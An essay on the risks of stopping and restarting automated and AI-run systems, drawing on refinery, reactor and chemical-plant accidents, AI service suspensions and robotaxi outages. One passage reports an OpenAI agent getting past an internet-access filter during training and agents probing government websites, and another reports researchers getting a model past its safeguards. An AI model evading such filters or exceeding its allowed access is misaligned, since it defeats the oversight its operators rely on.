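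One of the compressors was still running, and it carried the air into the vessels that separate light gases. Before 8 o'clock, the oxygen readings doubled from 3 to 6 per cent on four boilers elsewhere in the refinery that burned gas from these vessels and other sources. A technician looked into it, but the readings soon returned to normal. From about 9 o'clock, the valve that let gas out of the separation vessels stayed shut, so the air collected there. CSB calculates that about 0.2 per cent of the air entering the regenerator over four hours would have been enough to make the mixture explosive. Iron sulfide deposits inside the vessels, which can catch fire when they meet oxygen, ignited the mixture at 9:58. The crew was about two hours from inserting the metal plate that would have separated the two sides completely.

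An employee in the control room told investigators that "there really [was] no indication" of anything wrong. Two steel vessels shattered and threw more than a hundred fragments up to 1,200 feet. One punctured a tank of hot asphalt, which spread through the refinery and caught fire around noon. Thirty-six workers needed medical attention, the city evacuated 2,507 people, and the damage came to about $550 million. Nobody died, partly because many contractors were on a break, some of them in blast-resistant buildings. No fragment pierced a tank of highly toxic hydrofluoric acid, although it was closer to the explosion than the asphalt tank.

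The accident shows that stopping a process can remove a protection that exists only while the process runs. The moving powder was part of the product line and also a barrier against an explosion. CSB says that operators can't automate every step of such a shutdown, so they have to replace that barrier mostly by hand. CSB also concludes that the usual safeguards could have prevented the accident, so it isn't evidence that FCC units are inherently dangerous to stop.

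A fallback that could run this unit well might be unable to shut it down safely. If an AI had been conducting the shutdown and had been halted at 7 o'clock, whoever took over would have found the feed off, the temperatures normal and air leaking into the gas vessels. Leaving the valves and compressor as they were would have let the air keep leaking in.

### The shutdown command at Chernobyl

The danger at Husky built up over four hours, but at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, pressing the emergency shutdown button may itself have made an unstable reactor explode. The main source is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), in which safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) revised their 1986 conclusions.

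According to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*, the crew was preparing a test just before a routine shutdown to find out how long a turbine that was spinning down could power the reactor's cooling pumps. On the afternoon of April 25, the grid controller in Kiev asked them to postpone the test, and the reactor ran at about half power until late that evening. When the crew then reduced the power further, it fell almost to zero. They could raise it only to 200 megawatts, well below the planned 700, but went ahead with the test anyway.

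By now xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons and so dampens the chain reaction, had built up in the core. To keep the reaction going, the operators had pulled out almost all the control rods. In this type of reactor, graphite sustains the chain reaction while the cooling water absorbs some of the neutrons. Steam absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so under the conditions that night, the power rose as more water boiled. The added power boiled still more water, which raised the power again.

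The control rods should have broken this loop, because their upper part absorbs neutrons strongly. But most also had a long piece of graphite hanging below the absorber. When a rod was fully out, the graphite sat in the middle of the seven-metre core, with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. On a shutdown command, the rod moved down and the graphite pushed the water out of the bottom of its channel. Since graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water, the chain reaction in the lower part of the core sped up before the absorber reached it. The IAEA calls this a "positive scram" (a scram is an emergency reactor shutdown).

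A rod that was already partly inserted didn't have this problem, because its absorbing tip could take effect as soon as the rod moved. But that night nearly all the rods were out. The core was also so large that its upper and lower halves were running almost independently, so the absorbers entering at the top did little to slow the reaction in the lower half.

At 1:23:04 a.m., the crew shut off steam to the turbine, and the four pumps it powered began to slow. Thirty-six seconds later, an operator pressed the emergency button to insert the control rods. Three seconds after the button was pressed, instruments showed power rising rapidly to more than 530 megawatts. Six seconds later, a signal indicated that at least one fuel channel had burst. The rods needed 18 seconds to insert fully but jammed partway.

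The advisers don't claim to know exactly what started the surge, but they judge that the rods were "probably a decisive contributory factor". The slowing pumps probably also contributed by letting more water boil, and a burst channel or a failing pump could have set off much the same accident. In 1986 the advisers had written that an automatic trip, which the crew had blocked, would have saved the reactor, but in 1992 they wrote that it might well have destroyed the reactor slightly earlier, because it would have inserted the same rods.

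In control theory terms, the reactor had left the set of states from which this stop was safe. The reactivity margin, which expresses the remaining control as an equivalent number of standard rods, was supposed to show the operators how close they were to that point. The lower limit was 15, and a calculation after the accident put the actual value at 8. But the computer that calculated the margin was some 50 metres from the control desk, took 10 to 15 minutes per calculation, and had become unreliable during the test. The operators also thought the limit was only there to help them keep the power evenly spread, so they didn't know they needed to check the margin before pressing the stop button.

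Engineers had already discovered the effect in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The chief designer told the other plants about it and promised changes, but nobody made them. Apparently, many people believed that the conditions in which it mattered would never occur. This is a reason to test a stop from the unusual states in which people are most likely to want one, as well as from ordinary ones. It isn't an argument against emergency shutdown in today's reactors, because engineers redesigned the rods after the accident.

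### Stops that end quietly

Two famous accidents give a distorted picture of shutdowns, because investigators don't write long reports about uneventful ones. Figures in the refinery report allow a rough correction. According to CSB, there are about 500 FCC units in the world, and they average four to five years between planned shutdowns. That makes 100 to 125 planned shutdowns a year, or about 1,000 to 1,250 a decade. Husky's explosion ranks among the 35 most expensive accidents in the oil, gas and petrochemical industry since 1974, so there can't have been many like it. Even if there had been ten in one decade, about 99 per cent of planned shutdowns would have ended without one. The estimate covers only one type of unit and excludes emergency trips.

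A good record at a single plant proves much less. If Husky had followed the same five-year schedule since 1960, its crews would have shut the unit down about eleven times before 2018, presumably without an explosion. Even if each shutdown had a 24 per cent chance of causing an explosion, there would be a one in twenty chance of eleven in a row without one. Conditions were also different for the 2018 shutdown, because Husky had stopped venting steam and vapour into the open air, partly in anticipation of a new environmental rule. CSB found that this change made oxygen more likely to build up inside the unit.

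To show with 95 per cent confidence that halting a learned controller does serious harm less than once in a thousand times, a plant would need about 3,000 halts in a row without serious harm. At one halt a month, that would take 250 years. Some of the halts would also have to happen during upsets and partly completed shutdowns, which operators have good reason not to try on a real plant. They can test these cases on a simulator, but the results are reliable only if its model stays accurate when flows stop or reverse and instruments go off their scales.

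## Staying stopped and starting again

The accidents at Husky and Chernobyl happened during shutdown. A plant can also shut down without trouble and become dangerous hours or weeks later. In that case, the third premise, that the stopped state stays safe for as long as the stop lasts, is false. Nuclear reactors are a good test of this premise because physicists can calculate how much heat a reactor gives off after it stops.

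### Decay heat

Control rods normally end a reactor's chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel still contains many unstable atoms left by earlier fissions. These atoms keep decaying and giving off heat, known as decay heat, whatever the operators do.

The heat from a single short burst of fission falls off roughly as its age to the power −1.2. If a reactor ran for a time $T$ and stopped $t$ seconds ago, its youngest fragments are $t$ seconds old and its oldest are $t + T$. Adding up the heat over that range of ages gives a common approximation:

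$$\frac{P}{P_0} \approx 0.066\left[t^{-0.2} - (t+T)^{-0.2}\right]$$

$P$ is the decay heat, $P_0$ is the reactor's power before it stopped, and both times are in seconds. A large power station's reactor might produce 3,000 megawatts (MW) of heat, about a third of which becomes electricity. After a year's running, the formula gives:

| Time since shutdown | Decay heat (MW) |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 81 |
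| 1 hour | 32 |
| 1 day | 14 |
| 1 week | 8 |
| 1 month | 4 |

The decline is quick at first and then very slow, because the term $t^{-0.2}$ halves only when $t$ grows 32-fold. The 14 MW remaining after a day is enough to boil away about 22 tonnes of water an hour, so something has to keep supplying water or carrying off the heat. A stopped reactor is a clear example of the kind of safe state that the IEC says exists only while the equipment is continuously controlled.

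The three running reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan shut down as designed when a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck on March 11, 2011. The earthquake also cut off outside power, so diesel generators started up and ran the cooling systems. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded the site and submerged the main electrical equipment and the generators. By the formula, each of the two larger reactors would still have been producing about 27 MW of heat if it had been running for a year before the shutdown. Pumps driven by the reactors' own steam kept those two cool for another one to three days before the pumps failed too.

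CSB's *Organic Peroxide Decomposition, Release, and Fire at Arkema Crosby Following Hurricane Harvey* (2018) summarises the IAEA's findings on Fukushima, because a flooded chemical plant in Texas had raised some of the same problems. The fuel in three reactors melted, radioactive material escaped, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. Planners had assumed that a nuclear plant would never lose all its electricity for more than a short time. In 2009, a new assessment doubled the expected tsunami height to about 20 feet. The plant raised some pump motors but left the backup generators where they were, and the waves in 2011 were more than 30 feet high.

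An earlier shutdown would have given the crew more time to restore cooling, but they would still have had to restore it. Even if the operators had stopped the larger reactors a full day before the earthquake, each would have been producing about 11 MW of heat when the water arrived.

### How much of a reactor's risk comes from shutdown

Early studies of reactor risk focused on accidents at full power. In 1990, two French studies also estimated the risk of core damage while the reactor was shut down. Shutdown conditions accounted for about a third of the total risk in France's 900-megawatt plants and more than half in its 1,300-megawatt plants.

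The estimated risk from shutdown was lower at the larger plants, even though it made up a larger share of their total. Their total estimated frequency of core damage was about 10 in a million per year, compared with about 50 in a million at the smaller plants. Shutdown accounted for roughly 6 in a million at the larger plants and 16 in a million at the smaller ones. Its share was larger at the larger plants partly because their designers had reduced the other risks further.

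The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission sponsored two studies of reactor shutdowns, published in 1994 and 1995. At Surry, in Virginia, analysts looked at "mid-loop" operation, in which the crew drains the coolant to about the middle of the main pipes to work on other equipment. This leaves little water above the fuel, and the pumps that remove decay heat can suck in air and stop working. The estimated frequency of core damage was about 5 in a million per year, compared with 40 in a million at full power. At Grand Gulf, in Mississippi, the estimate was about 2 in a million for one stage of a refuelling shutdown, compared with 4 in a million at full power.

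These are annual totals, and the stages they cover are short. Surry would have to spend about 40 days a year in mid-loop for its hourly risk there to be as low as at full power. It probably spends far fewer, so its hourly risk in mid-loop is probably higher. The containment building may also be open for maintenance during a shutdown, so more radioactive material could escape if the core were damaged. All these numbers come from models that are more than thirty years old, and operators have changed equipment and procedures since. They are still good evidence that a shut-down reactor carries some risk.

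### First Chemical, 2002

First Chemical's plant in Pascagoula, Mississippi, made mononitrotoluene (MNT), which is used to make dyes and rubber chemicals and can decompose explosively when it gets too hot. A 145-foot steam-heated column separated the different forms of MNT. According to CSB's *Explosion and Fire* (2003), the company stopped feeding this column on September 7, 2002, because of a problem elsewhere in the plant. About 1,200 gallons of MNT stayed inside, with the steam still on. Demand was low, so the company decided to leave the column idle until after a plant-wide maintenance shutdown.

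On September 22, after a fire in another unit, operators closed the steam valves and believed they had isolated the column, but the valves leaked. Corrosion and erosion had eaten through one valve, which let through more than 180 pounds of steam an hour when CSB tested it after the accident. For the next five days, the bottom of the column never fell below about 149 °C, although without heat it should have cooled to air temperature.

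The MNT in the column finally cooled after September 29, when the plant shut down its boilers for maintenance and there was no steam left to leak. The plant restarted the boilers on October 5. By mid-morning that day, the MNT had reached about 213 °C, and it kept getting hotter. The column exploded early on October 13.

MNT can stay hot for some time before it starts to heat itself. In CSB's tests, this delay was about 35 days at 213 °C but only a little over one day at 234 °C, which the column reached a few hours before the explosion. The column's process safety time had therefore shrunk from weeks to about a day while it stood idle.

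Nobody noticed, although seven of the column's eight temperature sensors were working and the control system recorded steam flowing through lines that were supposed to be shut. The sensors had no alarms, and the operators weren't watching a column they thought was out of use. An alarm for a high liquid level sounded the day before the explosion, but an operator silenced it.

The company already knew how to prevent this. In 1996 it had studied the hazards of separating MNT in a different column, which worked one batch at a time, and had installed a device to cut off the heat automatically if that column got too hot. It did not do a similar study of the continuous column, which had run for years without trouble. But when the feed stopped and the MNT stayed inside, the continuous column became much like the batch one.

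Flying glass injured three employees in a control room about 50 feet from the column. A six-ton piece of steel flew 1,100 feet and landed near a tank of crude oil. In CSB's *Board to Conduct Full Investigation of First Chem Explosion* (2002), the lead investigator said "luck alone" had prevented a major chemical release.

### Torrance, 2015

People had mostly forgotten about the idle equipment at Pascagoula, but workers at ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California, were working on theirs. The refinery's fluid catalytic cracking unit, which was much like Husky's, exploded in a standby mode that the company called "Safe Park". CSB's *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Electrostatic Precipitator Explosion* (2017) gives the full account.

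On February 16, 2015, a machine on the air side of the unit began to vibrate too much, and the control system automatically put the unit into Safe Park. The system stopped the oil feed, closed the valves between the reactor and the regenerator, and sent steam into the reactor. Oil vapour stayed in the adjacent main column. The electrostatic precipitator also stayed on. It removes dust from the exhaust gas with charged plates, which spark in normal use. Two barriers were supposed to keep the vapour from reaching the precipitator: a plug of catalyst powder on top of the closed valves, and steam that kept the reactor at a higher pressure than the column.

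The catalyst barrier failed within minutes. Over six years, abrasive powder had worn away about 16 square inches of one valve, and the catalyst drained through it even though it was closed. The steam alone held back the vapour for nearly two days.

On the morning of February 18, workers wanted to open the machine that had caused the trip, but steam was escaping from the joint they needed to reach, so operators cut the main steam flow from about 20,000 pounds an hour to about 7,500. They relied on a document from a similar job in 2012, which gave 2,000 pounds an hour as the minimum. Nobody had calculated whether that was enough. One operator had asked whether it should be much higher, and a supervisor told him that the engineers had looked at it.

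Conditions had also changed since 2012, when the catalyst barrier had held and the pressure in the main column had been about half as high. In 2015, a leaking heat exchanger was adding light, easily vaporised oil to the column. With less steam to resist it, the vapour flowed back through the reactor and the worn valve to the precipitator. The precipitator exploded at 8:48, about 44 hours after the trip. Four contractors were hurt as they fled, and a large piece of debris landed close to tanks of hydrofluoric acid.

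The refinery's managers knew that the valve was leaking. That morning, one of them wrote in his notes, "Does the leaking spent slide valve invalidate the Variance?", referring to the 2012 document. ExxonMobil had a procedure for putting the unit into Safe Park and another for bringing it out, but none for keeping it there. No procedure specified how much steam pressure the managers needed, or when they had to end standby and shut the unit down completely.

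CSB gives four reasons why they didn't. Restarting from standby is quicker. Nobody analysed what it meant to rely on steam alone, and no procedure required a full shutdown. The company believed that a full shutdown was an unusual operation that could expose people to greater hazards. The accident record gives that belief some support, and waiting in standby may well have been right while both barriers were in place. The mistake was to keep treating standby as the cautious choice after one barrier was gone.

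The refinery ran at limited capacity for more than a year, which cost California's motorists an estimated $2.4 billion, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB issues final report on 2015 FCC unit blast at ExxonMobil refinery*. The CSB reports that the refinery's new owner has since written a Safe Park procedure.

### Arkema Crosby, 2017

Stopping production at Arkema's plant in Crosby, Texas, did almost nothing to reduce the danger, because the organic peroxides it had made were still in the warehouses. Some of them decompose and catch fire if they aren't refrigerated, so Arkema stored them at temperatures as low as −29 °C.

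According to CSB, Arkema halted production on August 25, 2017, as Hurricane Harvey approached, and left a crew on site. Two days later, rising water forced the crew to switch off one cold warehouse after another. The plant lost its main power early on August 28, and the crew had to turn off the backup generators because of the water. They moved more than 350,000 pounds of peroxide into nine refrigerated trailers, carrying the last containers by hand, but three trailers were stuck where the water threatened their fuel tanks.

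Emergency responders evacuated the crew on August 29. One trailer burned on August 31 and two more the next day. The other six stood on higher ground and were probably still cold, but no one could safely check. Responders set fire to them on September 3 because the evacuation might otherwise have lasted days or weeks longer. Twenty-one people had sought medical attention for exposure to fumes, and more than 200 residents were away from home for a week.

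The plant had several layers of protection: duplicate refrigeration systems, generators, liquid nitrogen as an alternative coolant, and the trailers. One flood disabled or endangered all of them, much as one wave had disabled several at Fukushima. Long-serving employees couldn't remember water deeper than two feet, but Harvey brought more than five feet to parts of the site. The plant's insurer had pointed out the flood risk a year earlier, though hardly anyone at the plant seems to have known.

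Decay heat fades, but these peroxides need refrigeration for as long as they exist. The plant could therefore be safe without any control only if someone used up, shipped out or destroyed the peroxides.

CSB advises plants to keep monitoring the temperature and pressure of equipment on standby, and to decide in advance when to empty it or shut it down fully. This advice would have helped at Pascagoula and Torrance, but the crew at Crosby watched closely and still ran out of ways to keep the peroxides cold.

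None of these plants had halted an AI system. But if halting one leaves a process running, the stop can last only as long as the fallback can run that process. At Yokkaichi, operators going back to adjusting the valves every 15 minutes would make about 2,900 rounds of adjustments in a month. A crew that can easily manage this for one shift may struggle to keep it up for thirty days along with its other duties.

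### Why restarts are hazardous

Equipment may have changed by the time anyone restarts it, even though CSB describes a shutdown as a startup in reverse. During a long stop, metal corrodes, valves stick, moisture gets into the compressed air that works the instruments, and people forget to turn alarms back on. AIChE's *Be Smart*, written for plants reopening after Covid restrictions, suggests recording the state of the plant "as found" and comparing it with the state the old startup plans were written for. CSB's *After Harvey* lists further things to check after a flood, such as tanks that may have floated off their foundations and water trapped in pipe insulation.

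Restarting a plant, like shutting it down, requires the crew to carry out steps they rarely practise, many of them by hand. CSB's *After Katrina* (2005) explains that starting a large plant means establishing stable flows, levels, temperatures and pressures, with many activities under way at once. The crew may also be tired from long hours during the shutdown and under pressure to restart the plant, according to CCPS's *Startup Hazards* (2005).

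Of the 38 major incidents that CSB had investigated since 1998, three happened during the startup of continuous equipment. They killed 22 people and injured more than 170. Three out of 38 is far from the majority that CCPS attributes to startups, but CSB counted batch startups separately and doesn't investigate a random sample of accidents. The death toll suggests that startup accidents can be unusually deadly, but CSB's figures are little evidence of how often they happen.

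Stopping a system sometimes creates a hazard. *Risk of Chemical Accidents During Process Startup*, a 2021 alert from the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency, describes an accident at a DuPont insecticide plant in La Porte, Texas. After a shutdown on November 10, 2014, a solid plug formed in a pipe. The crew spent several days finding it, then warmed the pipe with hot water and opened valves to relieve the pressure. When the plug dissolved, toxic liquid flowed through the vent system into a building, and the release killed four employees.

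Backup equipment, which people usually switch to when a system misbehaves, can be dangerous for the same reason. At the Williams olefins plant in Geismar, Louisiana, operators alternated between two heat exchangers and kept one as a spare. On June 13, 2013, they suspected that the one in use was fouled and began heating the spare so they could switch to it. Hydrocarbons had got into the spare while it was idle, and the closed valves on that side left them no room to expand. The exchanger burst, and the explosion and fire killed two people and injured 167.

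### Texas City and Bayer

The best-known startup accident happened at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, on March 23, 2005. After a maintenance shutdown, a crew was refilling a 170-foot distillation tower. They pumped in flammable liquid for about three hours without letting any out, contrary to the startup procedure. The level gauge covered only the bottom of the tower, and it showed the liquid below 10 feet and falling when it was actually at about 158 feet. A separate high-level alarm didn't sound.

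Liquid overflowed from the top of the tower and escaped into the open air through a vent stack. The vapour ignited, probably at an idling pickup truck. The explosion killed 15 people, all in or near work trailers parked close to the unit, and injured 180 others. In its final report, published in 2007, the CSB blamed much more than the crew. BP had started the unit knowing that some instruments didn't work. Operators had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 or more days in a row, and only one person was at the controls of three units. Liquid had also risen too high in most of the earlier startups investigators examined, so the crew had grown used to it.

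The explosion at Bayer CropScience in Institute, West Virginia, on August 28, 2008, is closer to restarting an AI-run system, because Bayer had upgraded the control system during the stop. The unit, which made the pesticide ingredient methomyl, had been shut down for a long time, and Bayer had also replaced a pressure vessel. During the restart, a runaway reaction burst the new vessel.

The CSB found that Bayer had not applied its usual pre-startup safety review to the new control system. Bayer also restarted the unit without testing and calibrating the equipment or giving the operators enough training on the new controls. Safety+Health's *CSB issues final report on Bayer blast* says that the explosion killed two workers and injured eight others, and that Bayer restarted the unit prematurely under pressure to resume production. Either control system, old or new, might have been adequate with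 a trained crew and a tested plant, but Bayer switched to the new one and restarted before the crew and equipment were ready.

### Restarting an AI-run system

Published accounts of accidents caused by switching a learned controller back on are hard to find, so the risks described here are inferences from the plant accidents and the reactor model.

A returning AI may act on old information. The earlier model of the polymer reactor, $dx/dt = 0.1x + u$, shows how much this could matter. Suppose that the reactor is 5 °C too cold when operators halt the optimizer, which is heating it as hard as it can ($u = 1$). The crew takes over and is later running the reactor steadily at 5 °C above its design temperature. If the optimizer comes back and uses its last stored reading, it will start heating at full power again. The deviation is then

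$$x(t) = 15e^{0.1t} - 10$$

and it reaches the 10 °C limit in 2.9 minutes. With no control at all, it would take 6.9 minutes, so here an optimizer with stale data is worse than none.

For an ordinary PID controller, engineers have a standard remedy called bumpless transfer. Before the controller takes over, they set its internal memory so that its output matches the valve's current position. This works because the controller stores very little, mainly the accumulated error. A learned optimizer may also store estimates, built up over weeks, of how reactive the feed is or how well the cooling jacket works. If a maintenance crew cleaned the jacket during the halt, the optimizer's old estimate is wrong and may be hard to find in the program.

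Fresh data isn't enough if the instruments are wrong. An optimizer reading the level gauge at Texas City would have received a number within the gauge's normal range and might have kept filling the tower.

Choosing which version of the model to bring back is harder. If people halted the optimizer because it had misbehaved, the same version may have the same fault. A changed version is a new controller, and they have to test it as one, as Bayer should have done. The supplier may not offer a choice. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 returned with altered safeguards, and a customer who had built a system around the old behaviour would have had to check that system again. Even a small update could matter to a plant if, for example, the new version refuses a request that the old one accepted.

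While the AI is stopped, the crew may change the recipe, find a new supplier, or take a pump out of service. An agent that buys supplies might restart after three weeks, see from its records that stocks are low, and reorder everything the staff have already ordered by phone. AIChE's advice to record the plant as found would apply too, but somebody also has to give that record to the AI in a form it can use.

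A restart can also endanger other equipment that is idle, as the boilers were at Pascagoula. If maintenance workers have opened the reactor's feed line during the halt, an optimizer that still treats the line as available could request flow through it. A physical lock on the valve would stop the flow, but a note in the control room might not.

The risks grow if many systems restart at the same time. AIChE notes that companies often shut down individual processes but rarely a whole plant, and that in a whole-plant restart, shared services such as steam and compressed air may start only shortly before the processes that need them. If a government stopped a widely used model and then allowed it back, thousands of organisations could restart in the same week. They would compete for the same few experts and depend on suppliers that were also restarting.

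They would all be under pressure to hurry. A company that has been losing money throughout a halt would probably be reluctant to wait six days, let alone repeat Yokkaichi's six-month trial without control.

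## Stopping systems that other people depend on

Companies hurry to restart a stopped system because people are going without what it provided. The fourth premise in the argument for shutdown is that people can get the AI's work done another way, or do without it. Whether they can depends mostly on what they kept when they adopted the AI, such as an older model, a trained crew or a valve that can still be turned by hand. A few cases give some evidence, starting with AI services that a government or the maker withdrew.

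### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On Tuesday, June 9, 2026, the AI company Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity, such as finding holes in software before attackers do. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, the company received a US government directive that barred foreign nationals from using either model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The ban applied both inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees.

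The directive required Anthropic to cut off only foreigners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check people's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everybody. The halt was complete because nobody had built the means for a partial one. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to suspend particular accounts, but that would have helped here only if Anthropic had also known which accounts belonged to foreigners.

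The government was reacting to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic considered the finding minor and objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That figure presumably counts everyone with access to the model, so it is a poor measure of how many people depended on it.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Customers using it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services had to wait longer. Some American organisations had already regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on June 26. Anthropic announced on July 1 that access to both models was restored, but The Tech Portal reports that Mythos 5 was still available only to a limited number of vetted US organisations.

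It is hard to find out what the suspension disrupted. Neither Anthropic's own accounts nor a law firm's guide in the National Law Review identifies a business that had to stop work. The guide describes companies that might face an interruption, and lists the kinds of system at risk: internal tools, sales platforms, customer workflows and code-management software that send requests to the model automatically. It singles out systems that adopt a supplier's newest model as soon as it appears, because their owners could have come to rely on Fable 5 without deciding to.

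Perhaps few people depended on Fable 5 when it was stopped, because it had been on the market for only three days. Nearly everyone who used it must have been using something else, or nothing, the week before. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running, so most customers could go back to them. Going back can still take work, because the guide advises companies to check whether their data-handling rules, promises to customers and validation procedures allow the substitute. A hospital or a bank might need more than an afternoon to do this.

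The Mythos partners probably lost more. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. If so, people protecting important software had to search for vulnerabilities with weaker tools for two weeks or longer. Whether they missed any as a result is unknown.

The case therefore shows only that people can do without a three-day-old model while its predecessor is still running. A harder test would be to withdraw a model that companies had built on for two years, along with the supplier's older versions. Fable 5's return brought a small improvement, because the service now passes requests blocked by the model's new safeguards to Opus 4.8. The switch to an older model is therefore used routinely, and people would notice if it stopped working.

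OpenAI halted some of its systems in September 2026. On September 20, one of its agents got past a filter on its internet access during training and sent queries to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead links the pause to incidents over the summer, in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites.

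Taking away a model's tools, such as web search, code execution and control of other software, leaves the model running but ends its authority to act, so it counts as a halt in the sense used here. It is unclear how much this affected paying customers. The press mostly described a pause in training, and outsiders seldom depend on a model that is still in training. But a company that uses an agent to file its invoices would lose nearly all of the agent's usefulness without the tools, even if the model could still answer questions about invoices.

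### Italy's programmers in 2023

The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky have measured the effect of one earlier withdrawal. On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced an order against ChatGPT, and OpenAI blocked the service in Italy for about four weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky calculated how much programmers' output on GitHub, a website where people store and share code, changed in Italy after the ban, then subtracted the change in other European countries. The subtraction removes anything that affected all the countries equally, such as a general slowdown before a holiday.

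*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the first version of the study, followed more than 8,000 users hour by hour. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Google searches and the use of Tor, a network that hides where a user is, suggest that output recovered partly because people found ways around the block.

A later version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covers more than 36,000 users. It reports instead that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Because the results changed so much between versions, the 50 per cent drop is weak evidence.

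Even if the first result is right, it's a weak guide to a general halt. Italians could get ChatGPT back by making their computers appear to be in France, which wouldn't have worked if the company had stopped the model everywhere. ChatGPT was also only four months old, so people had had little time to come to depend on it. On the other hand, the ban came with almost no warning, and a worker who loses a tool overnight probably needs a day or two to adjust, however good the alternatives are.

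ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports that 79 per cent of 459 security and compliance professionals surveyed had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Kiteworks, the software company that published the survey, sells security products, so the figure may be too high. But companies that have never stopped their agents haven't seen what breaks when they do. Darren Guccione, who runs another security company, told ITPro that smaller firms are likely to depend on the same few frontier models and so are at greater risk from a switch-off.

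### What a robotaxi is supposed to do when it can't go on

When a program that writes code stops, its users know at once and can decide what to do next. A driverless taxi that stops in the road can also affect people who have never used one.

SAE International, an engineering body, defines a "minimal risk condition" for self-driving cars in its standard J3016. It is a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. Ideally, the car parks on the shoulder with its hazard lights flashing. A car that has lost a sensor may only manage to stop in its lane, which can also count if nothing better is possible. This is the nearest thing a road vehicle has to a safe state, but it concerns only crashes, and a parked robotaxi that poses almost no risk of a crash may still block a fire engine.

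Which action carries minimal risk also depends on facts that the car may have wrong. On October 2, 2023, in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a woman and threw her in front of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped. According to Fortune (2024), it then misclassified the accident as a side-impact collision and began to pull over with the woman pinned underneath. It dragged her 20 feet, and she survived with severe injuries.

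After an ordinary side impact, clearing the lane is sensible because a stationary car endangers the traffic behind it. Here the robotaxi had already stopped, which was the safest state available for the woman beneath it, but it then moved to clear the lane. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the engineering consultancy Exponent found three errors behind this move. The system failed to detect where she was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own position.

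Cruise at first told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting her, which was true but left out the most important thing that happened next. A law firm's review, which Cruise published, found that the evidence did not establish that anyone at the company intended to deceive. California regulators suspended the company's driverless permits, and General Motors later gave up the robotaxi business.

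At 8:57 on the evening of March 31, 2026, robotaxis in the central Chinese city of Wuhan began to stop in the middle of the roads. They were run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu. A traffic police officer said at least 100 had stopped, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Some were on elevated roads, where passengers can't easily walk away, and people were trapped for up to two hours, as Gioino (2026) reports in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*. Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) describes cars standing in the fast lane with traffic passing on both sides. The police reported no injuries, but videos appeared to show that other vehicles had run into the back of some of the robotaxis, according to Wang in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility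 at scale*.

The police blamed a "system failure". TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) reports that industry analysts suspected a problem with the cars' cloud connection, or a flaw in their software, had triggered a "safe stop" in all of them. The analysts were guessing two days afterwards, while the investigation was still under way. If they were right, each car may have done what its designers intended. The designers would have considered one car losing its connection on a busy road, where other drivers can steer round it, but not a hundred cars doing so together.

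A driver who could see the whole situation would have stayed still in San Francisco and pulled over in Wuhan, so no fixed rule about stopping would have been right in both cities.

### The San Francisco blackout

The San Francisco blackout of December 20, 2025, is much better documented. A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city. Waymo, Google's sister company and the largest robotaxi operator in the United States, had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. It later answered regulators' questions in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (Waymo, 2026).

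The traffic lights had gone dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as the law requires of human drivers, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, though, a car requests confirmation from a person at Waymo that it is safe to proceed, and waits for the answer. Answers normally come quickly, but from about 5 p.m. there were far more requests than usual, the answers slowed down, and some cars stood waiting at intersections.

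The arithmetic of queues explains why this can go wrong so suddenly. Suppose that 20 people answer requests and each answer takes half a minute, so that together they can deal with 40 requests a minute. If 30 arrive every minute, the cars hardly wait. If 50 arrive, the backlog grows by ten a minute. After a quarter of an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the last in line will wait nearly four minutes. (These numbers are invented. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to give the ratio of its remote operators to its cars.)

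The human fallback was therefore large enough when cars needed help one at a time, but the blackout left many of them needing help at once for the same reason. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

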